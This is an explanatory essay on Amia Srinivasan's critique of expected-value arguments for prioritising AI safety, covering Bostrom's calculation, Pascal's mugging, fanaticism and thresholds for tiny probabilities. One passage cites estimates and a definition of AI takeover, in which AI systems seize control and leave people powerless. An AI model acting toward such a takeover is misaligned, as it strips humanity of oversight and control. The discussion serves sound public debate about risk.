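# Amia Srinivasan's critique of expected-value arguments for prioritising AI risk

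## What Srinivasan's essay says about AI and expected value

Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, published in the London Review of Books of 24 September 2015, reviews *Doing Good Better*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism for general readers. Srinivasan was then a lecturer in philosophy at University College London, and she has held the Chichele chair of social and political theory at Oxford since 2020. Most of the essay is about charity, capitalism and what people can be morally required to do. In two paragraphs, Srinivasan attacks the idea that preventing an AI catastrophe should come before helping the poor.

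Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It was still small in 2015, when Srinivasan listed its main organisations. Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord had started in 2009, asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their future income to charity, and the pledges had passed $400 million. 80,000 Hours gave career advice. GiveWell rated charities and, with the foundation Good Ventures, ran the Open Philanthropy Project, which made grants. The movement typically compared results per dollar. MacAskill estimated that $3,400 buys enough insecticide-coated bed nets to save one life from malaria, so a financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years would save around 580 lives.

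Effective altruists compare acts with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one charity will certainly save 5 lives, and another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise achieves nothing, the first has an expected value of 5 lives and the second has an expected value of 10 (0.01 × 1,000). Someone who goes by expected value picks the second, knowing that it will probably fail. MacAskill used the same method to advise an Oxford student who was considering a career in politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs. He combined that figure with a cautious guess at the resources an MP controls, and estimated the expected value of her candidacy at £8 million.

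An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the concept. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom added that, other things being equal, a risk is more serious if it is fairly probable and if human action can change that probability substantially. The calculation Srinivasan attacks assumes that people can hardly change the probability.

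### How the review gets to AI

Before turning to AI, Srinivasan criticises expected-value reasoning for relying on guesswork. She writes that MacAskill seems to think every moral calculation can be done on the back of an envelope, with any uncertainty about the figures included in the sum. She argues that these calculations become less useful as their inputs become less certain, until people fall back on common sense anyway. Nobody, in her view, needs a model to know that American prisons need fixing. She also asks what the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be, since calculating it would require putting a value and a probability on a world too different from this one to recognise.

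She then says it is "more worrying" than useless estimates that people can get the answers they want from the model. She introduces her two paragraphs on AI as an example of this bias and ends them with a list of Silicon Valley donors, which also suggests bias. Between these points, she makes an argument about expected value whose soundness doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Srinivasan's evidence is second-hand, as she acknowledges. It comes from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. His Vox report, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), described a movement that had begun with global poverty and was turning to computer science research to forestall an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by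 comparison. When he voiced doubts, the common answer was that even a very small likelihood of reducing AI risk trumps poverty relief, because 10^52 future people are at stake. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces this answer.

Another attendee supported Matthews's account in the comments under Ryan Carey's reply to him, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), confirming that they had heard the same reasoning. However, this reasoning was neither the movement's official position nor that of the book under review. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, the public answer to Matthews, rejected the "rounding error" remark and defended poverty relief partly for its permanent effect on living standards. Srinivasan says the issues closest to MacAskill's heart are cost-effective philanthropy, global poverty and career choice, and she quotes nothing from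 him in her two paragraphs on AI.

### Bostrom's calculation

The calculation comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which gives two versions. The modest version leaves out space travel and computer minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time who each live for about a century, there could be 10^16 more lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives. Bostrom correctly describes this as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

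Matthews and Srinivasan both took the large version. Here people master travel between the stars and learn to run human minds on computers, and the future holds 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. Bostrom gives this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He then supposes that someone reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. That is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. Multiplying the three numbers gives:

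10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 expected lives

Bostrom writes, and Srinivasan repeats, that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times" as much as a billion lives. But his premises imply a value of 10^30 lives, which is 10^21 times a billion. A hundred billion is only 10^11, so the printed figure is too low by a factor of 10^10, or ten billion.

The error doesn't undermine the logic, since the correct answer favours his conclusion even more heavily. But two critics, Matthews and Srinivasan, repeated the number without correcting it. Matthews also made an error of his own in the paragraphs that Boing Boing (2015) quoted. He explained the result as "100 billion more lives" than one would save by preventing the genocide of a billion people, which turns a ratio into a difference. Srinivasan kept the comparison with genocide but restored the ratio. The exact figure seems not to have mattered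 to either of them, as long as it was enormous.

More importantly, Bostrom picks 10^-20 as an absurdly small number to show how little risk reduction would suffice. It is not an estimate of how much any donation or research programme would lower the risk. The calculation also does not involve AI, and it applies just as well to asteroids and engineered plagues.

Bostrom also hedges the inference. He writes that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good one could provide for certain, such as saving a billion lives. In note 10, attached to this passage, he stresses that moral theories which add up value across people still have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. Srinivasan reports neither the hedge nor the note, so a reader of her review would take Bostrom to be more confident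 than he was. But in the abstract of the same paper he says, without any "might", that on many theories of value fairly small reductions in existential risk are worth an enormous amount. He goes on to recommend a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The people Matthews met at Google made the inference without the hedge.

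### The argument, step by step

Srinivasan was writing for a literary magazine, so the reader has to piece together the argument from her two paragraphs and a few earlier remarks. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. People should do the most good they can, and the measure of an uncertain act is its expected value. (She states this, as the effective altruists' view.)
2. Lives that may exist in the far future count in that sum much as present lives do. (The reader must supply this.)
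3. If humanity survives, 10^52 people might live, and this figure need have only a 1 per cent chance of being right. (Stated, from Bostrom.)
4. So a minute reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion people who are alive now. (Stated.)
5. So it is better to try to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe, with only a remote chance of success, than to help actual people. (Stated, as what the view implies.)
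6. AI is the existential risk on which money does most good, and research is the way to spend it. (Half stated. She reports that effective altruists worry most about AI and favour research, but not their reasons.)
7. So money should go to AI research before it goes to bed nets. (Stated, with a rhetorical question.)
8. That conclusion is absurd. (The reader must supply this.)
9. So something in the reasoning that led to it is wrong. (The reader must supply this too.)

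The premise about future lives can be much weaker than it looks. Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, observes that future people need only count to within some reasonable factor of present ones for their numbers to dominate. If the comparison is between 10^30 expected future lives and 10^9 present ones, the future lives still outweigh the present ones even when each is discounted by a factor of a billion billion. A critic who wants to block the argument here has to hold that merely possible people count for nothing or almost nothing.

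The sixth step has a gap, because Bostrom's calculation gives no reason to prioritise AI over any other existential risk. Scott Alexander made this point against Matthews in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), six weeks before the review came out. He noted that astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike fairly precisely, and that the whole argument applies to asteroids as well. Singling out AI requires claims about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how far research could reduce that likelihood, and Srinivasan discusses neither. She calls the risk "hypothetical" and the chance of doing anything about it "extremely remote", but she takes the remoteness from Bostrom's illustration and offers no argument that an AI catastrophe is improbable.

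The argument depends on its last two steps, and Srinivasan states neither. She stops at "Why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" and leaves the conclusion to serve as its own refutation. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, a respectable form of argument that is common in moral philosophy, but it persuades only readers who already find the conclusion absurd, and it doesn't tell them which premise to reject. Her wording suggests more than one answer. The contrast between a hypothetical risk and "actual living people" suggests that she objects to counting possible people, while the complaint about envelopes suggests that she objects to the numbers. Near the end of the essay she rejects the impartial standpoint from which effective altruists make such comparisons, which would mean rejecting the first premise and much else.

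Srinivasan never uses the term "Pascal's mugging", which philosophers apply to a case in which a vast but finite promised payoff makes an act with a minute chance of success look obligatory. Carey and Alexander had both applied it to Matthews's version of the argument. She also offers no rival rule for decisions, such as a threshold below which people may ignore a probability, a cap on how much value the future can hold, or a rate at which to discount that value. She comes closest when she remarks that effective altruists, like everyone else, must do "what strikes them as best". A reviewer can show that a method goes wrong without supplying a better one, but someone with £1,000 to give and an open mind about AI would not learn from the essay how to choose.

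### What "AI research" meant

Srinivasan says that the favoured remedy is more money for "AI research", and concludes that the movement's humanitarian logic ends in spending on computers. The phrase "AI research" misdescribes the remedy, because its supporters wanted to pay for safety research, meaning work on keeping powerful AI systems under control and harmless. On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute in Boston announced that it had chosen 37 research teams to receive about $7 million for work on "keeping AI robust and beneficial" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Elon Musk, whom Srinivasan lists among the donors, had provided most of the money. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, he was funding a $10 million programme whose first round was to give out roughly $6 million, and the Open Philanthropy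 Project added a grant.

The distinction mattered to these donors because they thought that ordinary AI research might make the danger worse. Matthews had raised the same worry, that efforts to reduce the risk might increase it. Carey answers in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that the main aim had for years been to advance safety technology faster than raw capability, and that the effort also included forecasting and work with politicians.

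Srinivasan is only partly to blame for the loose phrase. Matthews had written of "computer science research", and the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* announced money for "AI safety research teams" under a heading about "AI research grants". She could have checked the wording with MacAskill, since she had a lengthy discussion with him before publishing, according to the opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* on the effective altruists' own forum. The post's author praised the review as unusually thoughtful for outside criticism, and answered the AI passage using the phrase "AI safety research" without remarking on the difference. Srinivasan's jibe about computers depends on the looser phrase, but her comparison with bed nets does not, because money spent on safety research is also unavailable for fighting malaria.

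The next issue of the London Review of Books carried two letters about Srinivasan's review, neither of which discussed AI. Rajith Dissanayake wrote that people on Lake Tanganyika turn bed nets into fishing nets, which catch everything and leave little breeding stock. Yannis Gourtsoyannis, a doctor, disputed the claim that deworming does more for Kenyan schoolchildren than textbooks or teachers. He wrote that it rested almost entirely on one study from 2004 and that a reanalysis had since debunked it. Both letters challenged the small-scale interventions with measured effects, for which Srinivasan had been willing to trust the numbers.

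## Whether the case for AI safety is a Pascal's mugging

The term "Pascal's mugging" comes from a thought experiment about an unarmed robber who uses a calculation to persuade his victim to hand over money. The best-known version is Bostrom's three-page dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). It dramatises the problem with calculations like the one Srinivasan quotes, which Bostrom published four years later.

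In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return 100 livres the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which at those odds would double Pascal's money on average. Pascal reasonably answers that the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise doesn't raise the expected payoff.

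The mugger gets round this by claiming magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16, and by naming one probability for promises of every size he gives up his defence. He values his 10 livres at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days, so the expected gain in days is:

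10^18 × 10^-16 − 1 = 99

Pascal counts every extra day of happiness equally, doesn't discount the future and isn't averse to risk. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over his wallet.

Bostrom credits the name to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. Yudkowsky worried about how to design an AI that weighs hypotheses by their simplicity. A short description can specify a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the hypothesis loses plausibility. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

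Unlike Pascal's mugging, Pascal's wager relies on an infinite reward. It recommends belief in God because any chance of that reward outweighs any finite loss. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to dismiss, since for every god who rewards belief we can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinities cancel. Finite rewards and punishments cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. That is why Bostrom's mugger assures Pascal that his own powers are "strictly finite" when Pascal tries to blame the paradoxes of infinity.

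### Comparing the mugging with Bostrom's calculation

The calculation that Srinivasan quotes has the same form, with more extreme numbers.

| | The dialogue | The calculation |
|---|---|---|
| What one gives up | 10 livres, worth one happy day | The chance to save a billion living people |
| Payoff | 10^18 happy days | 10^52 future lives |
| Probability | 10^-16 | 10^-22 (a risk reduction of 10^-20, times a 1 per cent chance that the payoff is right) |
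| Expected gain | About 100 days | 10^30 lives |
| Who benefits | The person who pays | Mostly people who don't yet exist |
| Means | Magic | Unspecified, but natural |
| Who sets the payoff | The mugger, after hearing the probability | Bostrom, from assumptions about space travel and computing |

The last two rows favour the calculation. Nobody invented 10^52 in response to a sceptic's odds, and reducing the risk of extinction requires no magic. But these differences make the mugger less believable, and Pascal had already allowed for his disbelief when he put the probability at 10^-16. Someone who simply maximises expected value has to accept both the mugger's offer and the case for AI safety. The charge of mugging is therefore a fair criticism of this calculation.

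The mugging also doesn't depend on magic, as the philosopher Dylan Balfour showed in a 2021 sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy the stranger a pint. The descendant gives the plot a chance of one in a billion and the brewery story one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion (10^-15). The stranger then cites the 2013 paper with Bostrom's calculation for a modest estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth. The pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation.

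Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99 per cent. This only cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. (The mugger converts that into 200 days, but at his own figure of 20,000 days per life it should be 2,000.)

Balfour's mugger then says that every act has some minute chance of affecting human survival. Driving to one shop might mean colliding with an envoy on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, so the effects should cancel. The mugger answers that they would have to cancel exactly, and that any tiny difference would outweigh whichever shop has the better groceries. Pascal leaves the pub still committed to maximising expected value, but with no idea how to live by it. The dialogue is a good argument against acting on expected value when probabilities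 are as small as 10^-15, but it gives no reason to think that efforts to make AI safe have so small a chance of succeeding.

### Wiblin's estimate

Robert Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, made this point in December 2015, three months after the review. He complained that critics were using "Pascal's mugging" to dismiss AI safety without addressing why people worked on it. Most of them, he said, thought their chances of affecting the outcome were low but real, like those of a voter in an election or an extra researcher working on malaria. He gave an example of what such a person might believe. There is a 10 per cent chance that humanity creates a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, within 100 years. There is a 30 per cent chance that the safety problem can be solved with harder and earlier work. A team of five good people, working on it for their whole careers,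 would add a hundredth of that 30 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points. The team's chance of making a difference is then:

10% × 0.3% = 0.03%

Each member's share is 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000. This is six quadrillion times the risk reduction in Bostrom's calculation. For comparison, about 41,000 of 330 million Americans, or 1 in 8,000, die on the roads each year, and people wear seat belts to guard against a risk of that order.

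Wiblin accepted that his inputs might be far too optimistic, or that early work might do harm, and asked critics to argue about that instead. His estimate doesn't hold at every scale. Five hundred researchers contributing 0.006 per cent each would add up to 3 per cent, the entire chance of success that his assumptions allow (10 per cent of 30 per cent). He also treated five people as a 20 per cent increase in existing effort, which implies a field of about 25. One more researcher adds proportionately less to a larger field.

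Several people replied to Wiblin that he was defending a different argument from the one critics had heard. One said that Bostrom-style arguments made up most of the case for reducing existential risk that he came across. Another quoted a recent New Yorker profile of Bostrom, which repeated the figure of a billionth of a billionth of one per cent. Someone reported that Bostrom denied having put it that way to the journalist, and was told that the passage came straight from his paper. These replies support Srinivasan, because they show that she was criticising an argument people really made. But Wiblin was right that refuting that argument does not refute his own.

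### Counting only people alive today

At Wiblin's odds, the case for AI safety doesn't need an astronomical future. Suppose that a failure would kill everyone, and count only a population of 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive now. A researcher with a 0.006 per cent chance of preventing it saves, in expectation:

0.00006 × 8,000,000,000 = 480,000 lives

MacAskill's financier saves around 580 lives by paying for bed nets. The researcher's chance of success could be 800 times smaller than Wiblin's figure, or about 1 in 14 million, and the two careers would still save the same expected number of lives. This calculation is only an illustration, and it is open to every doubt about Wiblin's inputs. But the victims of the catastrophe would be living people, so even someone who thinks that merely possible people count for nothing could accept it, and Srinivasan's contrast between a hypothetical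 risk and "actual living people" doesn't apply.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this kind of case for governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. From published estimates for the next century (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war), they calculate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade. They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

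With a world population under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in a catastrophe of that size. The reduction in risk therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life. At that price, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent. About 80 per cent of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures are therefore worth more than they cost even if only the benefits to those Americans count.

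The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like this one and saying it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They give no separate result for AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list. On their other assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

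However, passing an American cost-benefit test is much easier than saving lives more cheaply than bed nets do. If $400 billion lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. With the 0.5 points that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, each life costs $16,000. MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with nets at $3,400. To match that without counting future generations, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 1,700. Shulman and Thornley's case is a good reason for a government to spend money on these risks, but not for a donor to stop buying nets.

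Shulman and Thornley also concede a point that Srinivasan would presumably agree with. They say that the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and they conclude that democratic governments cannot use it.

### Baseline risk and the chance of making a difference

People who defend AI safety against the charge of Pascal's mugging often answer that an AI catastrophe is quite likely. Thornley, who also rejects the charge, pointed out in 2026 that this answer is mistaken because it appeals to baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if a given person or group does nothing about it. Whether the case is a mugging depends instead on the probability that their act prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

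In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think it is absurdly unlikely that he can, but he reminds you that the number of people affected is ten times larger than your odds against him. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. He is right about the chance of hell, but that doesn't give you a reason to hand over your wallet.

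Thornley still thinks that an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough, because anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and chief executives who will decide. This argument is weak, because someone four acquaintances away from a president may have little influence on the president's decisions. A better reply is that if many small contributions add up to a substantial reduction in risk, people who care about the result should want all of them made, even though each contributor will probably change nothing. Governments are in an even stronger position, and Thornley accepts that if the baseline risk is high, it is safe to assume that the world, or the American government, could do something about it.

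A more damaging objection is that safety work can backfire. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects make a catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agrees that the calculation must include the chance of causing a catastrophe. If Wiblin's researcher has a 0.006 per cent chance of preventing one and a 0.004 per cent chance of causing one, the expected benefit drops from 480,000 lives to 160,000. If the chance of causing one is 0.007 per cent, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, and the researcher should not do the work.

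Srinivasan was already considering the right quantity when she wrote of "the probability of being able to do anything" about an existential risk, and of an "extremely remote chance" of preventing one. Evidence that the risk is high therefore doesn't refute her on its own, although estimates of the risk are now far higher than a reader of her review would guess.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, as Fortune (2026) reported. He considered the risk from existing models "low", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk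 than a 1% risk" (transcript in Patel's *Paul Christiano*, 2026). A takeover need not mean extinction. In a lecture that Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reported the same month, Christiano defined it as AI systems being in control and people being powerless to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Survey estimates vary widely. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but they had chosen to work on such risks. A much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023 asked a similar question about AI, with no deadline. Its 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 2023 survey remains a standard benchmark, and *Large language models put existential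 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with it.

These estimates are a reply to Srinivasan's word "hypothetical". They bear only indirectly on her "extremely remote chance", because the chance of making a difference is the baseline risk multiplied by the share of it that an act removes. To match the financier's 580 lives, a researcher would have to remove one part in 14,000 of the risk if the baseline is 0.1 per cent, or one part in 1.4 million if it is 10 per cent.

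But the share may be smaller when the baseline is high, since one reason to expect a catastrophe is that the problem is hard to solve. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Christiano told Patel that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down, which suggests that the companies could change it by whole percentage points. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano also thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. The comparison with Pascal's mugging fails for the people who run those companies. Whether it holds for a donor with £1,000 depends on how much of the risk that money can remove, which cannot be determined from either Hubinger's estimate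 or Christiano's.

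## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Srinivasan relies on her readers finding it absurd that a minute chance of protecting the future could be worth more than a billion living people. To avoid that conclusion, they have to reject at least one of the principles that lead to it. Philosophers have since worked out the options, and each has consequences that are hard to accept.

The view that any certain finite good is worse than a tiny chance of some large enough finite good is usually called fanaticism. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) defines it precisely as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

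Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept fanaticism, because a probability ε of gaining V has a higher expected value than a certain gain of v whenever V is greater than v/ε. In Bostrom's calculation v is a billion lives and ε is 10^-22, so V has to exceed 10^31 lives, and his figure is 10^52. But fanaticism alone doesn't imply his result, because it leaves open how large V must be, and a fanatic could consistently hold that 10^52 lives are too few. Someone who thinks that no number of future lives would be enough has to reject fanaticism, and this seems closer to what Srinivasan has in mind.

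### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to reject fanaticism. In its story there is no afterlife, but God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person accepts 50,000 trades in an hour and, predictably, dies that night.

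| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 per cent |
| 693 | 10^693 | About 50 per cent |
| 8,108 | 10^8,108 | About 0.03 per cent |
| 46,029 | 10^46,029 | About 10^-20 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | About 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks good, yet hardly anyone would swap a guaranteed year for the last ticket. Beckstead and Thomas call a person who would do so reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. They call a person who turns down one of the trades timid. At some point, a timid person won't accept a tiny drop in probability for any finite increase in the prize. Someone who stops after 8,108 trades, for example, won't give up a thousandth of a 0.03 per cent chance for a prize a trillion times as large.

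The only other possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which would mean that "better than" is not transitive. A person with these preferences could trade up to the last ticket, willingly exchange it for the first, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour rejecting transitivity, but they think it fair to take the option more seriously, given the problems with recklessness and timidity.

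This argument doesn't depend on multiplying values by probabilities, so people who never calculate an expected value still have to decide when to stop trading. The problem therefore remains even if Srinivasan's criticism of back-of-the-envelope calculations is right.

### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, and he illustrates it with a choice between two donations. A donor could spend $2,000 on bed nets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's intuition is that the donor should buy the nets, but he concludes that funding the research is better.

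He distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons not to dismiss a chance of 0.03 per cent on instinct. They are weaker reasons not to dismiss a chance of 10^-20, because they show people ignoring chances that plainly matter, and it is disputed whether a chance of 10^-20 matters.

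Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse. Suppose a donor thinks a certain long shot is no better than a safe option. She cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including life in the ancient Indus Valley, about which she knows little. Wilkinson proves that, if her uncertainty has the right shape, the long shot gives her at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. So she should prefer the long shot. But she already knows that if she learned exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, she would go back to thinking the long shot no better, whatever the answer. Wilkinson finds it more absurd for her to prefer the long shot only until she learns the facts than to accept fanaticism.

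However, fanaticism has a similar problem with infinite values. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite good does too. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that a fanatic must therefore keep looking for actions that make infinite value very slightly more likely. It is implausible that all such effects cancel out exactly. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who can either build a utopia or research ways to achieve infinite value, although they are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. Fanatical descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research and never stop.

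Fanaticism is therefore an unreliable basis for prioritising AI safety. A fanatic working on AI safety would have to abandon it if somebody described a slightly better chance of infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that pursuing AI safety and seeking infinite value might coincide in practice, since a civilisation that survives and flourishes is in the best position to find infinite value if it exists. Even so, the fanatic's main reason for preventing a catastrophe would be the remote chance of infinite value, and the people the catastrophe would kill would hardly matter by comparison.

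Beckstead and Thomas also show that a person can become reckless without believing that recklessness is right. Suppose she is unsure which moral theory is true and treats this like any other uncertainty, weighting each theory's verdicts and adding them up. If she gives any weight to a theory with no upper limit on value, her combined scale has no upper limit either, and that reckless theory determines her choices in extreme cases. Srinivasan mocks the idea that any uncertainty "can be priced into the model", and mentions that MacAskill wrote his doctoral dissertation on modelling moral uncertainty. Her suspicion is well founded here, because weighting theories this way lets whichever one assigns the largest values determine the result.

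### Refusing it

Timidity is harder to defend for lives saved than the story of the tickets suggests. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that, if switched on, it saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. This is clearly an improvement. He can keep improving it, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, with the probabilities unchanged. After 1,000 improvements in all, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who prefers the original machine to the last one, however many lives the last one could save, has to reject at least one of these improvements.

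One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. If no future could be worth more than 10^31 lives, a 10^-22 chance of such a future would never be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. The ceiling could be much lower without affecting Wiblin's case for AI safety. Suppose that nothing is worth more than saving the 8 billion people alive now, and that value rises in proportion to lives saved up to that point. A team with a 0.03 per cent chance of saving them would still do as much good, in expectation, as saving 2.4 million people.

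A ceiling on value leads to odd choices even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the limit, and you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The ceiling implies that you should choose the first, because the additional happy years add less value than the additional second of misery takes away. A ceiling on the value of the whole world has even stranger results. If enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would have only trivial value, a conclusion Srinivasan is unlikely to welcome.

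In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 as an example of a threshold. This would rule out Bostrom's calculation, which uses a probability of 10^-20, but not Wiblin's case, which uses 0.03 per cent, 30 times the threshold. Any other threshold between the two figures would have the same result. Monton's rule therefore supports Srinivasan's objection to the calculation she quotes, but it doesn't help her against people who think they have a realistic chance of making AI safer.

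One problem with a threshold is that creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating one with a probability just above it. Dividing up an act can also change the verdict. Suppose that Wiblin's team costs £10 million over 40 years (five people at £50,000 a year) and that 10,000 donors give £1,000 each. If the 0.03 per cent is spread evenly, each donor has a chance of 3 in 100 million. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, every donor should ignore that chance, even though the donors' combined chance of 0.03 per cent is well above the threshold. A workable rule would have to apply to the fund as a whole.

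Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason for ignoring some small probabilities, which is that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine them precisely. This reason applies well to a probability of 10^-20, since no evidence could distinguish it from 10^-21. The argument doesn't set a sharp threshold, and it implies that whether we may ignore a probability depends on how good our evidence is as well as how small the probability is.

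Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to avoid both ceilings and thresholds. He quotes the same calculation as Srinivasan and says that the long shot seems optional, not irrational. His rule is stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose one gamble has a 1/2 chance of 1 unit, and another has a 1/3 chance of 1 unit and a 1/3 chance of 2. The second dominates because its chance of at least 1 unit is 2/3 rather than 1/2, and its chance of 2 is 1/3 rather than zero.

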